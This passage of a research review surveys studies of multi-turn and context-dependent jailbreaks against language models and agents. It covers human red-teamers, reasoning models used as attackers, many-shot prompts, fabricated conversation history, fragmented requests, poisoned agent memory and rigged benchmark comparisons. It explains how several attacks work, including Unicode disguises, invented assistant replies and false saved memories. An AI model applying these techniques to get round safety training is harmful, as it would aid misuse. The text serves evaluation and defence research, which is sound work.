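The red-teamers did less well on a fifth model, whose developers had tried to remove dangerous biological knowledge through unlearning. They spent 240 hours in total on 43 questions. Their success rate was 25.6 points above that of the pooled automated attacks, but lower than on any of the HarmBench defences. Li and colleagues suspect that extracting technical knowledge takes expertise that most of the red-teamers lacked.

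### Turns, people or disguises

In Li and colleagues' study, the automated attackers had one turn and the human attackers had many, so the results don't show how much of the humans' lead came from the extra turns and how much from skill. The humans could also send unlimited messages within their 30 minutes and choose among three settings for the randomness of the replies, and they drew on tactics from dozens of commercial red-teaming projects. Li and colleagues warn against treating the figures as a one-to-one comparison.

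The 91.62% figure doesn't show that the attacks needed several messages, because people who are free to send five messages will often do so even where one carefully written message would have worked. Testing this would require giving the same red-teamers the same 30 minutes but allowing only one message per conversation. Li and colleagues suggest this as future work, along with condensing successful conversations into single prompts.

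Disguised text is a third possible explanation for the humans' lead. One of the published conversations uses the Opposite Day tactic, in which Unicode look-alike characters obscure the harmful request. Red-teamers described Opposite Day as their main tool against DERTA and useful against CYGNET, though LAT was almost immune to it. Against RR, several red-teamers succeeded by inventing new words for forbidden terms, which is close to the word substitution that Handa and colleagues tested. HarmBench's automated attacks did not re-encode requests, so some of the humans' lead may come from disguises that a single-turn suite could include. How much is unknown, because red-teamers labelled each success with only one main tactic even when they had combined several.

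*A Representation Engineering Perspective on the Effectiveness of Multi-Turn Jailbreaks* (2025) reports that automated Crescendo attacks succeeded 54.2% of the time against a model protected by circuit breakers, with up to ten turns and ten retries after refusals. In earlier work, unfamiliar single-turn attacks succeeded an average of 3.8% of the time against the same kind of defence. The automated result is close to the 51.7% that Li and colleagues' red-teamers achieved against RR, which suggests that human skill isn't essential for a large gap between multi-turn and single-turn success rates.

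The match is only rough, because the 54.2% is a rate per attempt, the 51.7% is a rate per behaviour, and the goals were different. The scores from the model that judged the Crescendo attacks also sometimes differed from the researchers' own judgments of what counted as a success, so the researchers carried out five attacks by hand to check that the method worked. The Crescendo result also includes retries, so it doesn't isolate the effect of multiple turns.

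The red-teamers' comments show why retries matter. RR often produced gibberish after a single trigger word, which made the conversation useless, so they had to go back or start again. LAT was also hard to get to cooperate after a refusal, whereas DERTA and CYGNET would often return to the subject. A suite that allowed several turns but no restarts might therefore make RR and LAT look much stronger than they would be against an attacker who keeps retrying.

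Li and colleagues released their successful attacks as the Multi-Turn Human Jailbreaks dataset, which contains 2,912 prompts from 537 conversations. They removed all the models' replies, along with sensitive and export-controlled material, including many attacks involving biology, chemistry and cybersecurity. Researchers can apply to use the data for non-commercial purposes. When the prompts are replayed against a new model, they no longer adapt to its replies, so a low attack success rate is weak evidence of how the model would fare against the people who wrote them.

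### Reasoning models as attackers

Human red-teamers are expensive, so the threat would grow if a model could replace them with little set-up. Hagendorff, Derner and Oliver tested whether models could do this in *Large reasoning models are autonomous jailbreak agents* (*Nature Communications*, 2026). The attackers were DeepSeek-R1, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Grok 3 Mini and Qwen3 235B, all reasoning models, which work through a problem step by step before they answer. The nine targets included GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 70B.

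Hagendorff and colleagues put one of 70 harmful requests into the attacking model's system prompt, along with advice on persuasion and on handling refusals. The conversation opened with "Hi!" and ran for ten turns without human help. Three judge models scored every reply from 0 to 5, where 5 meant instructions detailed enough for a layperson to follow.

As attackers, DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini usually stopped pushing once the target complied, while Grok kept requesting more detail. Qwen often announced its tactics in advance, which helped the targets refuse, or slipped out of its role and argued for safety. Flattery and rapport-building were the most common techniques, followed by claims that the request was for education or research.

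### What the 97.14% counts

The study reports an overall success rate of 97.14%, meaning that 68 of the 70 requests drew at least one reply with the top harm score across all targets, attackers and turns. This is not the share of conversations that ended in a jailbreak. Each request was tried with 36 pairings of attacker and target, with ten replies per pairing, so it had 360 chances to succeed. If each pairing had an independent 9.4% chance of success, the overall rate would still be about 97%.

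Other counts from the same experiment give very different impressions.

| What is counted | Share with the top harm score |
|---|---|
| Requests, all attackers and targets pooled | 97.14% |
| Requests, DeepSeek-R1 attacking all nine targets | 90% |
| Requests, Qwen3 235B attacking all nine targets | 12.86% |
| Requests, all four attackers on DeepSeek-V3 | 90% |
| Requests, all four attackers on GPT-4o | 61.43% |
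| Requests, all four attackers on Claude 4 Sonnet | 2.86% |
| Single replies, cybercrime requests (the highest category) | 7.89% |
| Single replies, drug requests (the lowest category) | 2.31% |

The Financial Express rightly cautions against treating 97.14% as a universal jailbreak rate. The rates for individual targets are more useful. In 2025, Claude 4 Sonnet complied with only two of 70 requests, even with four attackers taking turns.

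The high threshold makes the successes more serious than those in HarmBench, which counts a clear attempt even if the content is wrong. The judges' average scores closely matched those of the three researchers on 100 replies. But Hagendorff and colleagues couldn't confirm that all the top-scoring replies gave accurate instructions.

Hagendorff and colleagues ran two control experiments to find out what caused the successes. In the first, they sent each request directly to the targets. The weakest target, DeepSeek-V3, gave a top-scoring reply to only 4.28% of the requests, so the conversations clearly contributed to the successes. But some of the difference comes from extra chances, because a direct request produced one reply per target and the conversations produced 40.

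In the second, DeepSeek-V3, which isn't a reasoning model, played the attacker on ten of the requests. Only four of the 900 replies reached the top score, and the average was 0.885 out of 5. Hagendorff and colleagues conclude that advanced reasoning is essential to the attack, but their results make that doubtful. Qwen3 235B is a reasoning model and its average was even lower, at 0.55, so reasoning evidently doesn't guarantee a good attacker. A single non-reasoning model is also weak evidence that an attacker needs reasoning.

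The attack needed a carefully developed system prompt as well as a capable model. When the system prompt contained only a brief instruction to jailbreak the target, the attackers didn't appear to succeed. The prompt that worked was the result of extensive testing, and the attackers mostly used the persuasion strategies it listed. Hagendorff and colleagues withheld it because other people could reuse it without any skill of their own.

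They also tried a simple defence, adding a fixed note to every message that told the target to refuse firmly if any earlier message had asked for or built towards something harmful. With DeepSeek-R1 attacking on ten requests, only five of 900 messages then drew a top-scoring reply, and the average peak score fell from 4.019 to 2.552. This fits the idea that gradual attacks work because models give too little weight to where a conversation has been heading. A general reminder to be careful might have worked just as well, but they didn't test one. They also didn't measure how many harmless conversations the note would cut short.

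## Attacks that rely on context already in place

Suppose a customer types "now do the same for the second one" into the bakery's chat window just after the assistant has translated the name of the first cake into French. She is asking for another translation. The same message is a context-dependent attack if the assistant has just listed the first cake's ingredients and amounts, because she is then asking for another secret recipe.

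A filter that checks one message at a time receives the same eight words in both cases, so it has to treat them alike. If it flags the message 30% of the time, it blocks 30% of the translations and misses 70% of the attacks. The two error rates always add up to 100% for this message, so changing the filter's setting lowers one only by raising the other.

Besides earlier turns, a deployed assistant may have context that a fresh test conversation lacks, including a system prompt, a long document the user pasted in, notes saved from previous chats, and results from tools such as web search. Much of this can reach the model in a single request, so the number of turns in a suite is a poor guide to whether it covers attacks that rely on this context.

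### Harm carried by a pronoun

In *CoSafe*, Yu, Li and colleagues (2024) tested dialogues in which the last question refers back to a harmful subject without naming it. They had GPT-4 expand 1,400 harmful prompts, 100 in each of 14 categories, each into a three-turn dialogue. The final question used a phrase such as "a person with this condition" in place of the original term. A classifier marked the replies of five small open models as harmful or harmless.

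| Model | Harmful replies, original prompt | Harmful replies, dialogue |
|---|---|---|
| Alpaca 7B | 34.7% | 53.5% |
| Llama 2 7B | 14.5% | 39.4% |
| Llama 3 8B | 34.9% | 11.0% |
| ChatGLM3 6B | 7.4% | 13.5% |
| Mistral 7B | 16.6% | 15.3% |

The dialogues made Llama 2 far less safe but Llama 3 far safer. Yu and colleagues found that Llama 3 refused more often in the dialogues, and that the extra context sometimes helped a model avoid an unsafe reply. They checked 50 dialogues and found that GPT-4's rewriting had changed the meaning or weakened the attack in three, which is too few to explain such a large improvement in Llama 3's safety.

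Their paper also reports an "attack success rate", but it is based on how the harmlessness scores GPT-4 gave fell from the original prompt to the dialogue. The rate is 30.5% for Llama 3, even though harmful replies became much rarer, so it isn't comparable with attack success rates in other papers.

Yu and colleagues had the models work out what each reference meant and rewrite the question before answering. Harmful replies fell from 13.5% to 9.7% on ChatGLM3 and from 15.3% to 12.9% on Mistral. A system prompt that told the models to be safe did slightly better, so the benefit may not have come from resolving the references.

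### Hundreds of invented examples

In many-shot jailbreaking, the attacker fills the prompt with invented exchanges in which an assistant answers questions it should refuse, then adds the real question. At the bakery, the prompt might show an assistant giving out many secret bun recipes before the customer asks about lemon cake. In *Many-shot Jailbreaking*, Anil, Durmus and colleagues (2024) sent the whole invented dialogue as a single query. On Claude 2.0, the attack never worked with five examples but worked consistently with 256. For one set of harmful requests, the success rate was still rising when the prompt reached nearly 70,000 tokens.

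They found that the effect of *n* examples follows a power law:

$$-\mathbb{E}\big[\log P(\text{harmful reply}\mid n)\big]=C\,n^{-\alpha}+K$$

The left side measures how unlikely the model is to give a particular harmful reply, so a lower value means a more effective attack. *C* sets the starting level, α sets how quickly more examples reduce it, and *K* is the level it approaches as *n* grows. As an invented example for a single question, suppose that *C* is 8, α is 0.5 and *K* is 0.

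| Examples in the prompt | Right side of the formula | Chance of the harmful reply |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 | 0.03% |
| 4 | 4 | 1.8% |
| 16 | 2 | 13.5% |
| 64 | 1 | 36.8% |
| 256 | 0.5 | 60.7% |

A tester who stopped at four examples would probably conclude that the attack doesn't work, even though nothing changes abruptly between four and 64. Anil and colleagues therefore measured probabilities directly instead of counting successes, which let them detect changes in the attack's strength even when it almost always failed.

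The formula also shows why ordinary safety training helped only up to a point. Training made a harmful reply less likely at the start but did not reduce α. If *C* doubled to 16 in the example, the attacker would need four times as many examples for the same chance of success. Anthropic's *Many-shot jailbreaking* (2024) similarly reports that training a model to refuse these prompts only delayed the jailbreak. Classifying and modifying the prompt before it reached the model worked better, and in one case cut the ASR from 61% to 2%.

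Harmless tasks follow the same kind of power law, which suggests that the attack uses the model's general ability to learn from examples in a prompt. If so, it may be hard to remove the weakness without damaging that ability. *Mitigating Many-Shot Jailbreaking* (2025) replicated the power law on Llama 3.1 8B.

Kim, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *What Really Matters in Many-Shot Attacks?*, question how much the content of the examples matters. They filled the context of Llama and Qwen models with up to 128,000 tokens of harmful examples, harmless examples or meaningless placeholder text. On the Llama 3.1 models, harmless examples and placeholder text worked about as well as harmful examples or better. As the context grew longer, attack success peaked at 512 to 1,024 tokens, fell, and rebounded near the maximum.

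But these prompts also opened with a jailbreak instruction. When Kim and colleagues replaced it with a safe instruction, the models mostly resisted the added text until the context was nearly full.

Many-shot attacks still affect some recent open models. In *What Do Safety-Aligned LLMs Learn From Mixed Compliance Demonstrations?*, Dai and Patel (2026) presented up to 128 examples as earlier conversation turns. Llama 3.1 8B, OLMo 3.1 32B and Gemma 4 31B generally complied with more harmful requests as the share of harmful examples grew. GPT-OSS-20B rarely complied, whatever the mix. Dai and Patel counted every reply that wasn't a refusal as compliance, so their rates don't show how useful the answers were.

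### History that the model never wrote

Many model services don't store conversations. Instead, the user's software sends the full history with each request, and the service accepts it as genuine. *Jailbreaking is (Mostly) Simpler Than You Think* (Russinovich and Salem, 2025) describes the Context Compliance Attack, which exploits this. The attacker inserts a made-up assistant reply into the history so that the model appears to have already agreed to help.

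Russinovich and Salem tried each of 11 tasks up to five times and checked the outputs by hand. The attack succeeded on all 11 tasks with Llama 3.1 8B, nine with GPT-4.5 and six with o1, but on none with either Llama 2 model. Some tasks were fairly mild, such as a swearing-filled rant about inflation. They don't report how the models responded to direct requests, so it is unclear how many successes depended on the invented history.

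The attack involves a conversation of several turns but needs only one request. Microsoft's red-teaming toolkit, PyRIT, files it under single-turn attacks.

Where the invented text appears also seems to matter. *ContextualJailbreak* (2026) compared the same content sent as earlier turns and as one long message, and the earlier turns worked better on every model tested. However, the attacks came from a search designed around simulated conversations, which may have favoured that format. *What Matters For Safety Alignment?* (2026) found a related risk on commercial models when services let users write the beginning of the assistant's reply.

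Russinovich and Salem propose that services store the conversation history themselves, which is expensive at scale, or add a cryptographic signature that reveals any changes. Neither would stop someone from pasting an invented dialogue into an ordinary message, since the user did send that message. Signatures also might not stop an attacker from deleting a refused question and trying again, because the shorter history is still genuine. People who run an open model on their own computers control everything it receives, so the check would have to be part of the model.

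The bakery's customers can't insert assistant replies through the chat window, but a developer with API access often can. A tester therefore needs to know which interface an attacker would have.

### Requests scattered through long documents

A long document can contain all the parts of a request without stating the whole request anywhere. One page of a bakery handbook might mention writing out a full method with amounts, and another might name the lemon cake. A customer then asks the assistant to combine them.

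Fu, Shahgir and colleagues tested this with 100 AdvBench requests and 15 models in *Do Reasoning LLMs Refuse What They Infer in Long Contexts?* (2026). They divided each request into two to four fragments, placed them in contexts of up to 64,000 tokens, and ended each context with a neutral question. For comparison, they placed the complete request in the same contexts. The table gives the percentage of safe replies for requests divided into two fragments.

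| Model | Complete request, 64,000 tokens | Two fragments, no added text | Two fragments, 64,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 100% | 87% | 82% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 100% | 84% | 58% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 98% | 91% | 44% |
| Qwen3-Next 80B Thinking | 100% | 57% | 69% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 96% | 48% | 16% |
| Average of all 15 | 95% | 60% | 45% |

Fu and colleagues found that dividing the request reduced safe replies from 100% to 60% on average, and that adding other text to lengthen the context reduced them by another 15 percentage points. The effect of length varied by model, and Qwen3-Next became safer with longer context.

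An attack counted as successful only if the judge gave the reply the top score, so a model that couldn't piece the request together would look safe. Fu and colleagues found that models could accurately reassemble harmless requests divided in the same way, which suggests that many of the unsafe replies came from models that inferred the aim and didn't refuse. More reasoning effort led to more refusals but didn't eliminate unsafe replies.

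Giarrusso and colleagues use the term "context saturation" for attacks that bury a request in a very long prompt. *When Refusals Fail* (Hadeliya, Jauhar et al., 2025) measured the effect of length alone by adding random text to plainly stated tasks for AI agents. With 200,000 extra tokens, GPT-4.1-nano's refusal rate for harmful tasks rose from about 5% to 40%, while GPT-5's rate stayed very high. Grok 4 Fast's rate fell from about 80% to 10% according to the abstract, but only by half according to the results section.

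Fewer refusals did not make Grok more useful to an attacker, because at that length it could no longer complete even the harmless tasks. GPT-4.1-nano's success on harmless tasks also fell, from 80% to 40%. A test of long contexts therefore needs harmless tasks at the same context length to distinguish weaker safety from weaker ability.

### Agents in a simulated control room

An agent's context also includes text from web pages, files and other agents, some of which an attacker may have written. *NRT-Bench* (2026) tests a team of agents that runs a simulated nuclear power plant. The same model plays all five roles, including a senior operator with final authority and an adviser who reviews decisions. In each session, the attacker can send up to ten messages, posing as an outsider, an insider, a supplier or a compromised helper agent. After each message, the attacker gets a partial summary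 of what happened.

An attack succeeds if the plant loses any of the six critical safety functions that the simulator tracks, so the main score doesn't depend on a judge's reading of a reply. However, the plant is an abstract model made of text, so the results show how the agents respond to attackers, not how a real reactor would behave.

In one experiment, an attacking model generated new attacks against each of two models. In another, four models faced the same 149 recorded sessions.

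| Model | New attacks that succeeded | Recorded attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 mini | 23.7% | 11.4% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 37.5% | 8.7% |
| Gemma 4 26B | – | 12.1% |
| Qwen3.5 35B | – | 11.4% |

Haiku was clearly the weaker of the two models against new attacks but had the lowest rate against recorded ones. That lead is small, with rates ranging from 8.7% to 12.1%, or 13 to 18 sessions. The recorded rates may also underestimate what a live attacker could do, as with Li and colleagues' replayed prompts.

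In *NRT-Bench*, 50 of the 149 sessions defeated at least one model and none defeated all four. The paper therefore describes the models' failures as nearly disjoint, but the results would look similar if each model failed independently at its own rate. About 55 sessions would then defeat at least one model, and probably none would defeat all four. Each model faced each session only once, so it isn't clear whether particular attacks reliably defeat particular models.

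The effect of a defence also seemed to depend on the model. With all the optional guardrails on and the plant in its normal state, adding the adviser cut successful attacks on GPT-5.4 mini from 20.8% to 1.4%. On Haiku, the rate rose from 33.3% to 43.1%. In the logs, Haiku, as adviser, approved many requests from impostors that GPT-5.4 mini vetoed. With about 72 sessions per setting, the drop for GPT-5.4 mini is unlikely to be due to chance, but the rise for Haiku could be.

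The benchmark can also test single messages, but its main results come from longer sessions and don't show how many of the attacks a single-turn version would have missed.

### False memories that outlast a conversation

Some assistants save notes for later conversations. Suppose a bakery's assistant summarises a supplier's brochure and saves as fact the brochure's claim that the bakery's owner shares recipes with wholesale customers. A month later, a wholesale customer asks for the lemon cake recipe, and nothing in his conversation looks like an attack.

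*MemoryDojo* (2026) describes memory over a series of sessions as

$$c_t=\rho(M_{t-1},x_t),\qquad M_0=\emptyset$$

where $x_t$ is the user's prompt in session *t*, $M_{t-1}$ is the memory left by the previous session, and ρ is the process that retrieves the relevant notes, $c_t$. A suite that starts every test afresh covers only the first session, when the memory is empty.

Even tests designed for agents can miss this kind of attack. *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* (2026) points out that AgentDojo and InjecAgent, two widely used benchmarks, plant malicious text and measure its effect within the same session. The paper introduces a benchmark that separately measures whether the text enters the agent's memory and whether the agent retrieves it later. If an agent saves 60% of the planted claims and later acts on half of those, the attack succeeds for 30% of the claims, but a test that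 ends with the first session would record no harm.

Commercial assistants are vulnerable too. In *Hidden in Memory* (2026), outside text caused ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini to save false memories about the user. These memories could affect later conversations after the original text was gone. Defences based on prompt instructions worked inconsistently.

Keeping a false memory out seems easier than limiting its effects afterwards. *When Malicious Instructions Persist* (2026) tested a prompt-based defence on two agent systems and found that it greatly reduced the number of malicious instructions saved, but gave little protection against those already stored. However, *MemPoison* (2026) found that checks at the time of saving became much less effective against attacks more complex than directly saving false information. In such attacks, a claim might arrive in several harmless-looking pieces or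 have no effect until a particular topic comes up.

### When context works against the attacker

More context can also make a model more cautious, as it did for Llama 3 in Yu and colleagues' dialogues. Dai and Patel likewise found that Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 4 31B complied with fewer harmful requests when they added harmless questions and answers to a many-shot prompt. For Gemma, their fitted model implies that 31 harmless examples would roughly halve the odds of compliance. Dai and Patel suggest that the examples reinforce the language model's role as a helpful and harmless assistant.

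The effect varied by model. Harmless examples made no clear difference to OLMo and slightly increased compliance by GPT-OSS-20B, though from a very low level. The Llama 3.1 result seems to conflict with Kim and colleagues' finding that harmless examples can help an attack, but that study used a jailbreak instruction and much longer prompts, either of which might explain the difference. Dai and Patel also found that the most recent examples had the most influence, so an attacker may be able to limit the protective effect by putting the harmful ones last.

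An invented history can also make an agent suspicious. In one trial in *AI Agents May Always Fall for Prompt Injections* (2026), an attacker's email claimed that the user had already approved a standing arrangement. The agent noted that it couldn't verify this and responded more cautiously than it had to the best of the earlier emails, which had made no such claim.

Assistants don't always check what other agents tell them. *ConVerse* (2025) studied conversations between an assistant and outside agents that tried to extract private information. In one, the outside agent claimed that diving centres now required paperwork from the user's doctor. The assistant never asked which centre or which policy. *ConVerse* suggests giving assistants a way to check such claims against sources that the user trusts.

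## What extra turns add when attempts and grading are held equal

Most of the multi-turn attacks described so far had more chances to succeed than the single messages they competed with. Suppose each attempt at a request has a 3% chance of success and the attempts are independent. The chance that at least one of ten attempts succeeds is

$$1-(1-0.03)^{10}\approx 26\%$$

A tester could measure an attack success rate of 3% for one message and 26% for a ten-turn conversation even if the conversation only gave the attacker ten independent chances at 3% each.

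Real attempts aren't independent, so the formula can be wrong in either direction. If three out of 100 requests succeed every time and the other 97 never do, the average is still 3% per attempt, but ten attempts succeed on the same three requests as one attempt. When requests differ in difficulty, plain repetition does worse than the formula predicts. An attacker who learns from each refusal can do better than it predicts, but a refusal that stays in the conversation may make the next one more likely.

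In *Comparison requires valid measurement*, Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) tested the effect of repetition alone. They sent 160 prompts to Llama 2 7B, an open model from 2023, without a jailbreak, and sampled 50 replies to each at a setting that makes replies very random. For 83% of the prompts, the judge marked at least one reply as harmful. In Chu and colleagues' earlier study, the best of 17 jailbreaks reached 88% on the same model with about 50 tries per prompt, and most of the others stayed below 60%. The two studies used different judges, and some of the prompts weren't really harmful (one asked for tips on using adult dating apps). The 83% is therefore a poor measure of the model's safety, but it shows that repetition alone can set a high baseline.

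Chouldechova and colleagues also found a published comparison that gave one attack 392 replies per prompt and GCG only one. The reported attack success rates (ASRs) were 89% for the first attack and 31% for GCG. With 392 tries, a prompt that works 1% of the time has a 98% chance of succeeding at least once.

Their data show why the average rate per attempt can't predict the result of many attempts. On a set of 100 prompts, a single reply was harmful about 20% of the time at most randomness settings, but the share of prompts broken at least once in 49 replies rose with randomness. If every prompt had the same 20% chance, 49 replies would break nearly all of them at any of those settings. At low randomness, many prompts had almost no chance of success. Extra randomness gave more of them a small chance on each attempt, so repeated attempts could succeed.

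### Five turns against one message

*AutoAdv* (Reddy, Zagula and Saban, 2025) compares single-turn and multi-turn attacks. The attacking model, Grok 3 Mini, rewrites a harmful request from AdvBench and sends it to the target. If the judge decides the attempt failed, the attacker reads the reply and writes a follow-up in the same conversation. The attack stops at the first success or when it runs out of turns. Against Llama 3.1 8B, it succeeded 35% of the time with one turn and 86% with up to five.

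Reddy and colleagues attribute the increase to gradual steering and suggest that long exchanges wear down a model's defences. But five independent attempts with a 35% chance each would produce almost the same result:

$$1-(1-0.35)^5\approx 88\%$$

The conversation may still have helped. Some requests are harder than others, so five unconnected messages would probably have succeeded less than 88% of the time. To find out, a tester would have to let the same attacker send one message in each of five fresh conversations and grade the replies with the same judge. Reddy and colleagues don't report such a test.

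More turns also give the judge more chances to make a mistake. If it wrongly marks 5% of harmless replies as harmful, and its errors are independent, it will record a success in 23% of conversations where the model refuses five times in a row. Reddy and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't have people review the verdicts on a large scale.

### Five multi-turn attacks with the same budget

*MT-JailBench* (May 2026) measured how much of a reported attack success rate comes from the budget and the judge. Zhang, Wei and colleagues ran five multi-turn attacks on the same 159 HarmBench behaviours: Crescendo, Foot-in-the-Door, ActorBreaker, X-Teaming and Chain of Attack. Chain of Attack moves towards the goal in steps and can backtrack repeatedly when a line of questioning fails.

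Each attack ran once with settings close to those in its original paper, allowing up to 50 exchanges with the target, and then again with at most ten exchanges, three retries per turn and no restarts. In a separate check, Zhang, Wei and colleagues counted a success only if three judges agreed. Two judges, from Chain of Attack and Foot-in-the-Door, give a yes or no verdict. The third, from ActorBreaker and X-Teaming, grades harmfulness on a five-point scale.

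The table gives the ASR on GPT-4o before the slash and on GPT-5 after it.

| Attack | Original budget, own judge | Limited budget, own judge | Original budget, all three judges | Limited budget, all three judges |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crescendo | 74.2% / 24.1% | 79.3% / 24.8% | 64.8% / 19.0% | 67.3% / 18.3% |
| X-Teaming | 87.9% / 56.6% | 71.7% / 31.8% | 72.6% / 37.7% | 59.8% / 25.2% |
| Chain of Attack | 92.5% / 81.1% | 80.5% / 45.9% | 49.1% / 20.8% | 44.7% / 11.3% |
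| ActorBreaker | 64.8% / 35.2% | 30.8% / 15.1% | 43.4% / 25.8% | 19.5% / 10.7% |
| Foot-in-the-Door | 86.8% / 71.1% | 79.3% / 65.4% | 17.6% / 12.0% | 17.6% / 7.6% |

The limited budget cut ActorBreaker's ASR on GPT-4o from 64.8% to 30.8%. ActorBreaker normally switches to a new plan when one fails, and X-Teaming restarts in a similar way, so both lose a lot when they can't start over. Crescendo hardly depended on the larger budget. Its ASR on GPT-4o rose five points under the limited budget, but that is only eight behaviours out of 159 and is probably chance, since a smaller budget gives an attacker no obvious advantage.

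Together, the two controls changed how the attacks ranked. On GPT-5, Crescendo rose from last under the original conditions to second with both controls applied, while Chain of Attack fell from first to third. A tester who chose the attack with the highest published score would have chosen one that owed much of its lead to extra searching and a lenient judge.

All five attacks in this comparison are multi-turn, so we can't tell how much the extra turns contributed without knowing how often ten separate messages would have succeeded. Crescendo's success rates of 67.3% on GPT-4o and 18.3% on GPT-5 show only that an attack can succeed within ten exchanges under a strict standard.

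### When the judges disagree

Foot-in-the-Door's attack success rate on GPT-4o fell from 86.8% under its own judge to 17.6% when all three judges had to agree, with no change to the budget. At least one other judge rejected about four in five of the successes that the attack's own judge had accepted, compared with about one in eight for Crescendo. Multi-turn attacks often end in replies that are hard to classify, such as a refusal of the last request after earlier replies have given away useful parts of the answer.

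Requiring all three judges to agree doesn't establish which one is right, because one overly strict judge can veto every success. It may also undercount successes for an attack that uses a lenient judge to decide when to stop. If Foot-in-the-Door's own judge accepts a partial answer, the attack ends before eliciting a fuller answer that might have satisfied all three.

Using the same judge for every attack doesn't guarantee equal grading either. Let α be the true success rate, *t* the share of real successes that the judge recognises, and *f* the share of failures that it wrongly marks as successes. Chouldechova and colleagues show that the expected result for single attempts is

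$$\mathbb{E}[\mathrm{ASR}]=t\,\alpha+f\,(1-\alpha)$$

Suppose two attacks each truly succeed half the time, and the judge is right about 80% of the replies to each. If *t* is 90% and *f* is 30% for one attack, its measured ASR is 60%. If they are 76% and 16% for the other, its measured ASR is 46%. The 14-point gap comes entirely from the judge making a different mix of mistakes on each attack.

The judge's accuracy could easily differ between single messages and conversations. A reply such as "use twice as much for the second one" may be impossible to grade without the earlier turns, while a reply to a complete request is easy to grade alone. Chouldechova and colleagues therefore recommend reporting the judge's accuracy separately for each target and each attack method.

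### Single messages and conversations under one judge

*Not All Turns Matter* (He, Wen and colleagues, 2026) directly compared single-turn and multi-turn attacks on three open models, using 414 harmful requests from three benchmarks. The HarmBench classifier judged every attack. Each figure in the table is the average of the attack success rates on the three benchmarks.

| Attack | Format | Qwen2.5 7B | Llama 3.1 8B | gpt-oss-20b |
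|---|---|---|---|---|
| AutoDAN-Turbo | Single-turn | 71% | 47% | 4% |
| Jailbreak-R1 | Single-turn | 43% | 31% | 3% |
| PAIR | Single-turn | 30% | 26% | 4% |
| Crescendo | Multi-turn | 56% | 22% | 8% |
| MUSE-A | Multi-turn | 44% | 16% | 5% |
| X-Teaming | Multi-turn | 44% | 36% | 35% |
| ActorBreaker (under its earlier name, ActorAttack) | Multi-turn | 37% | 37% | 35% |

On Qwen and Llama, the best single-turn attack beat all four multi-turn ones. On gpt-oss-20b, the single-turn attacks almost always failed, while X-Teaming and ActorBreaker succeeded about a third of the time. Averaging over all three models hides this difference, since the single-turn attack AutoDAN-Turbo succeeded 40.9% of the time and the multi-turn attacks between 21.7% and 38.4%. A single-turn suite would have missed a serious weakness in gpt-oss-20b, although a tester who looked only at Qwen could reasonably have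 concluded that extra turns were unnecessary.

Crescendo and MUSE-A did little better than the single-turn attacks on gpt-oss-20b, so having several turns wasn't enough to make an attack much more effective. Crescendo had strong results in *MT-JailBench*, but the targets, settings and judging were different. He et al. used the same requests and judge throughout, but the attacks differed in how their messages were written and how many times they called the target, so the results don't isolate the effect of turns.

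*MultiBreak* (2026) reports a clearer advantage for conversations. It compared single-turn and multi-turn prompts with the same harmful aims, allowed one attempt per prompt, and found that the gap widened with the number of turns. This is evidence against the idea that multi-turn attacks succeed only through restarts. But a different program generated the single-turn prompts, so their wording may have been weaker. The benchmark also grouped its prompts by the number of turns they needed to succeed. Shorter attacks had probably failed on the requests that took six turns, which would widen the gap for the longest conversations.

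### Learning from refusals without a shared conversation

An attacker can also learn over several rounds while the target starts fresh each time. *Adaptive Adversaries* (Jain, Hartmann and Li, 2026) tests this in 21 scenarios where the attacker controls part of the target's input. In one, the target reviews conference papers, and the attacker writes the authors' rebuttal to get a weak paper accepted. In another, the target turns meeting transcripts into task lists, and the attacker writes part of the transcript.

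The attacker gets up to 15 rounds and has access to its previous attempts, the target's replies and the scorer's feedback. The target receives only the current input, so the attacker can't build up a friendly context. Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro each served as both attacker and target, across 945 contests. The table shows how the ASR against each target changes with the number of rounds counted.

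| Rounds counted | Claude Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.4 | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 0% | 1.0% |
| 3 | 3.8% | 2.2% | 5.1% |
| 5 | 4.1% | 3.8% | 7.3% |
| 10 | 7.3% | 6.7% | 13.0% |
| 15 | 7.9% | 9.5% | 16.8% |

Across all three targets, the first round produced three successes in 945 contests, or 0.3%, so a suite that scored only the first attempt would have found almost nothing. At that rate, fifteen independent attempts would succeed in about 5% of contests, but Jain and colleagues observed 11.4%. This suggests that the attackers learned, though three successes are too few to give a reliable starting rate.

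A control experiment by Jain and colleagues provides much better evidence. One group of attackers kept their usual memory, while another could not see any previous attempts or replies. Both groups had 15 attempts per contest. The attackers with memory won 13 of 36 contests. Those without it won none in 540 attempts, so retries alone did not work on these tasks.

The experiment covered only three scenarios. Two of the 13 wins came from a code-review task in which the target approved code that the attacker had repaired, which is arguably the right decision. Without those two, the result is 11 wins to none. Opus was the attacker in 11 of the original 13 wins and GPT-5.4 in the other two, so the benefit of feedback seems to depend on how well the attacker can use it. The attackers also received the scorer's feedback, which a real attacker might not have.

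The successful attacks were often specific to one model. Jain and colleagues replayed each of 62 successful message sequences three times against each of the three models. The sequences worked in 67.2% of trials against the model they had originally worked against and in 11.8% of trials against the other two. Results also varied between runs, since about a third of the replays against the original model failed with the same messages.

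Programs checked the outputs in this benchmark, which removes some but not all of the disagreement between judges. The main checks found 108 successes, and a broader version that also counted protected text the target quoted while refusing found 152.

Jain and colleagues also report that pooling the three attackers uncovered 1.7 to 2.2 times as many distinct successful inputs as the best attacker alone. But the pool had three times as many contests, and its totals are the sums of the three attackers' successes because no two attackers ever produced exactly the same winning text. That is unsurprising for long messages, so the result doesn't show that the attackers found different weaknesses.

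### Successful conversations flattened into one message

If spreading an attack over several turns itself makes it stronger, putting the same questions into a single message should weaken it. *One-Shot is Enough* (Ha, Kim and colleagues, 2025) tested this on the 537 conversations that Li and colleagues' red-teamers had produced. A program copied the user's messages from each conversation into a bulleted list, a numbered list or a short piece of code, and left out the model's replies.

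The judge scored each reply on the StrongREJECT scale from 0 to 1, and Ha and colleagues counted 0.25 or more as a success.

| Target | Original conversation | Bulleted list | Numbered list | Code | Best of the three |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 71.5% | 81.4% | 68.2% | 85.8% | 89.0% |
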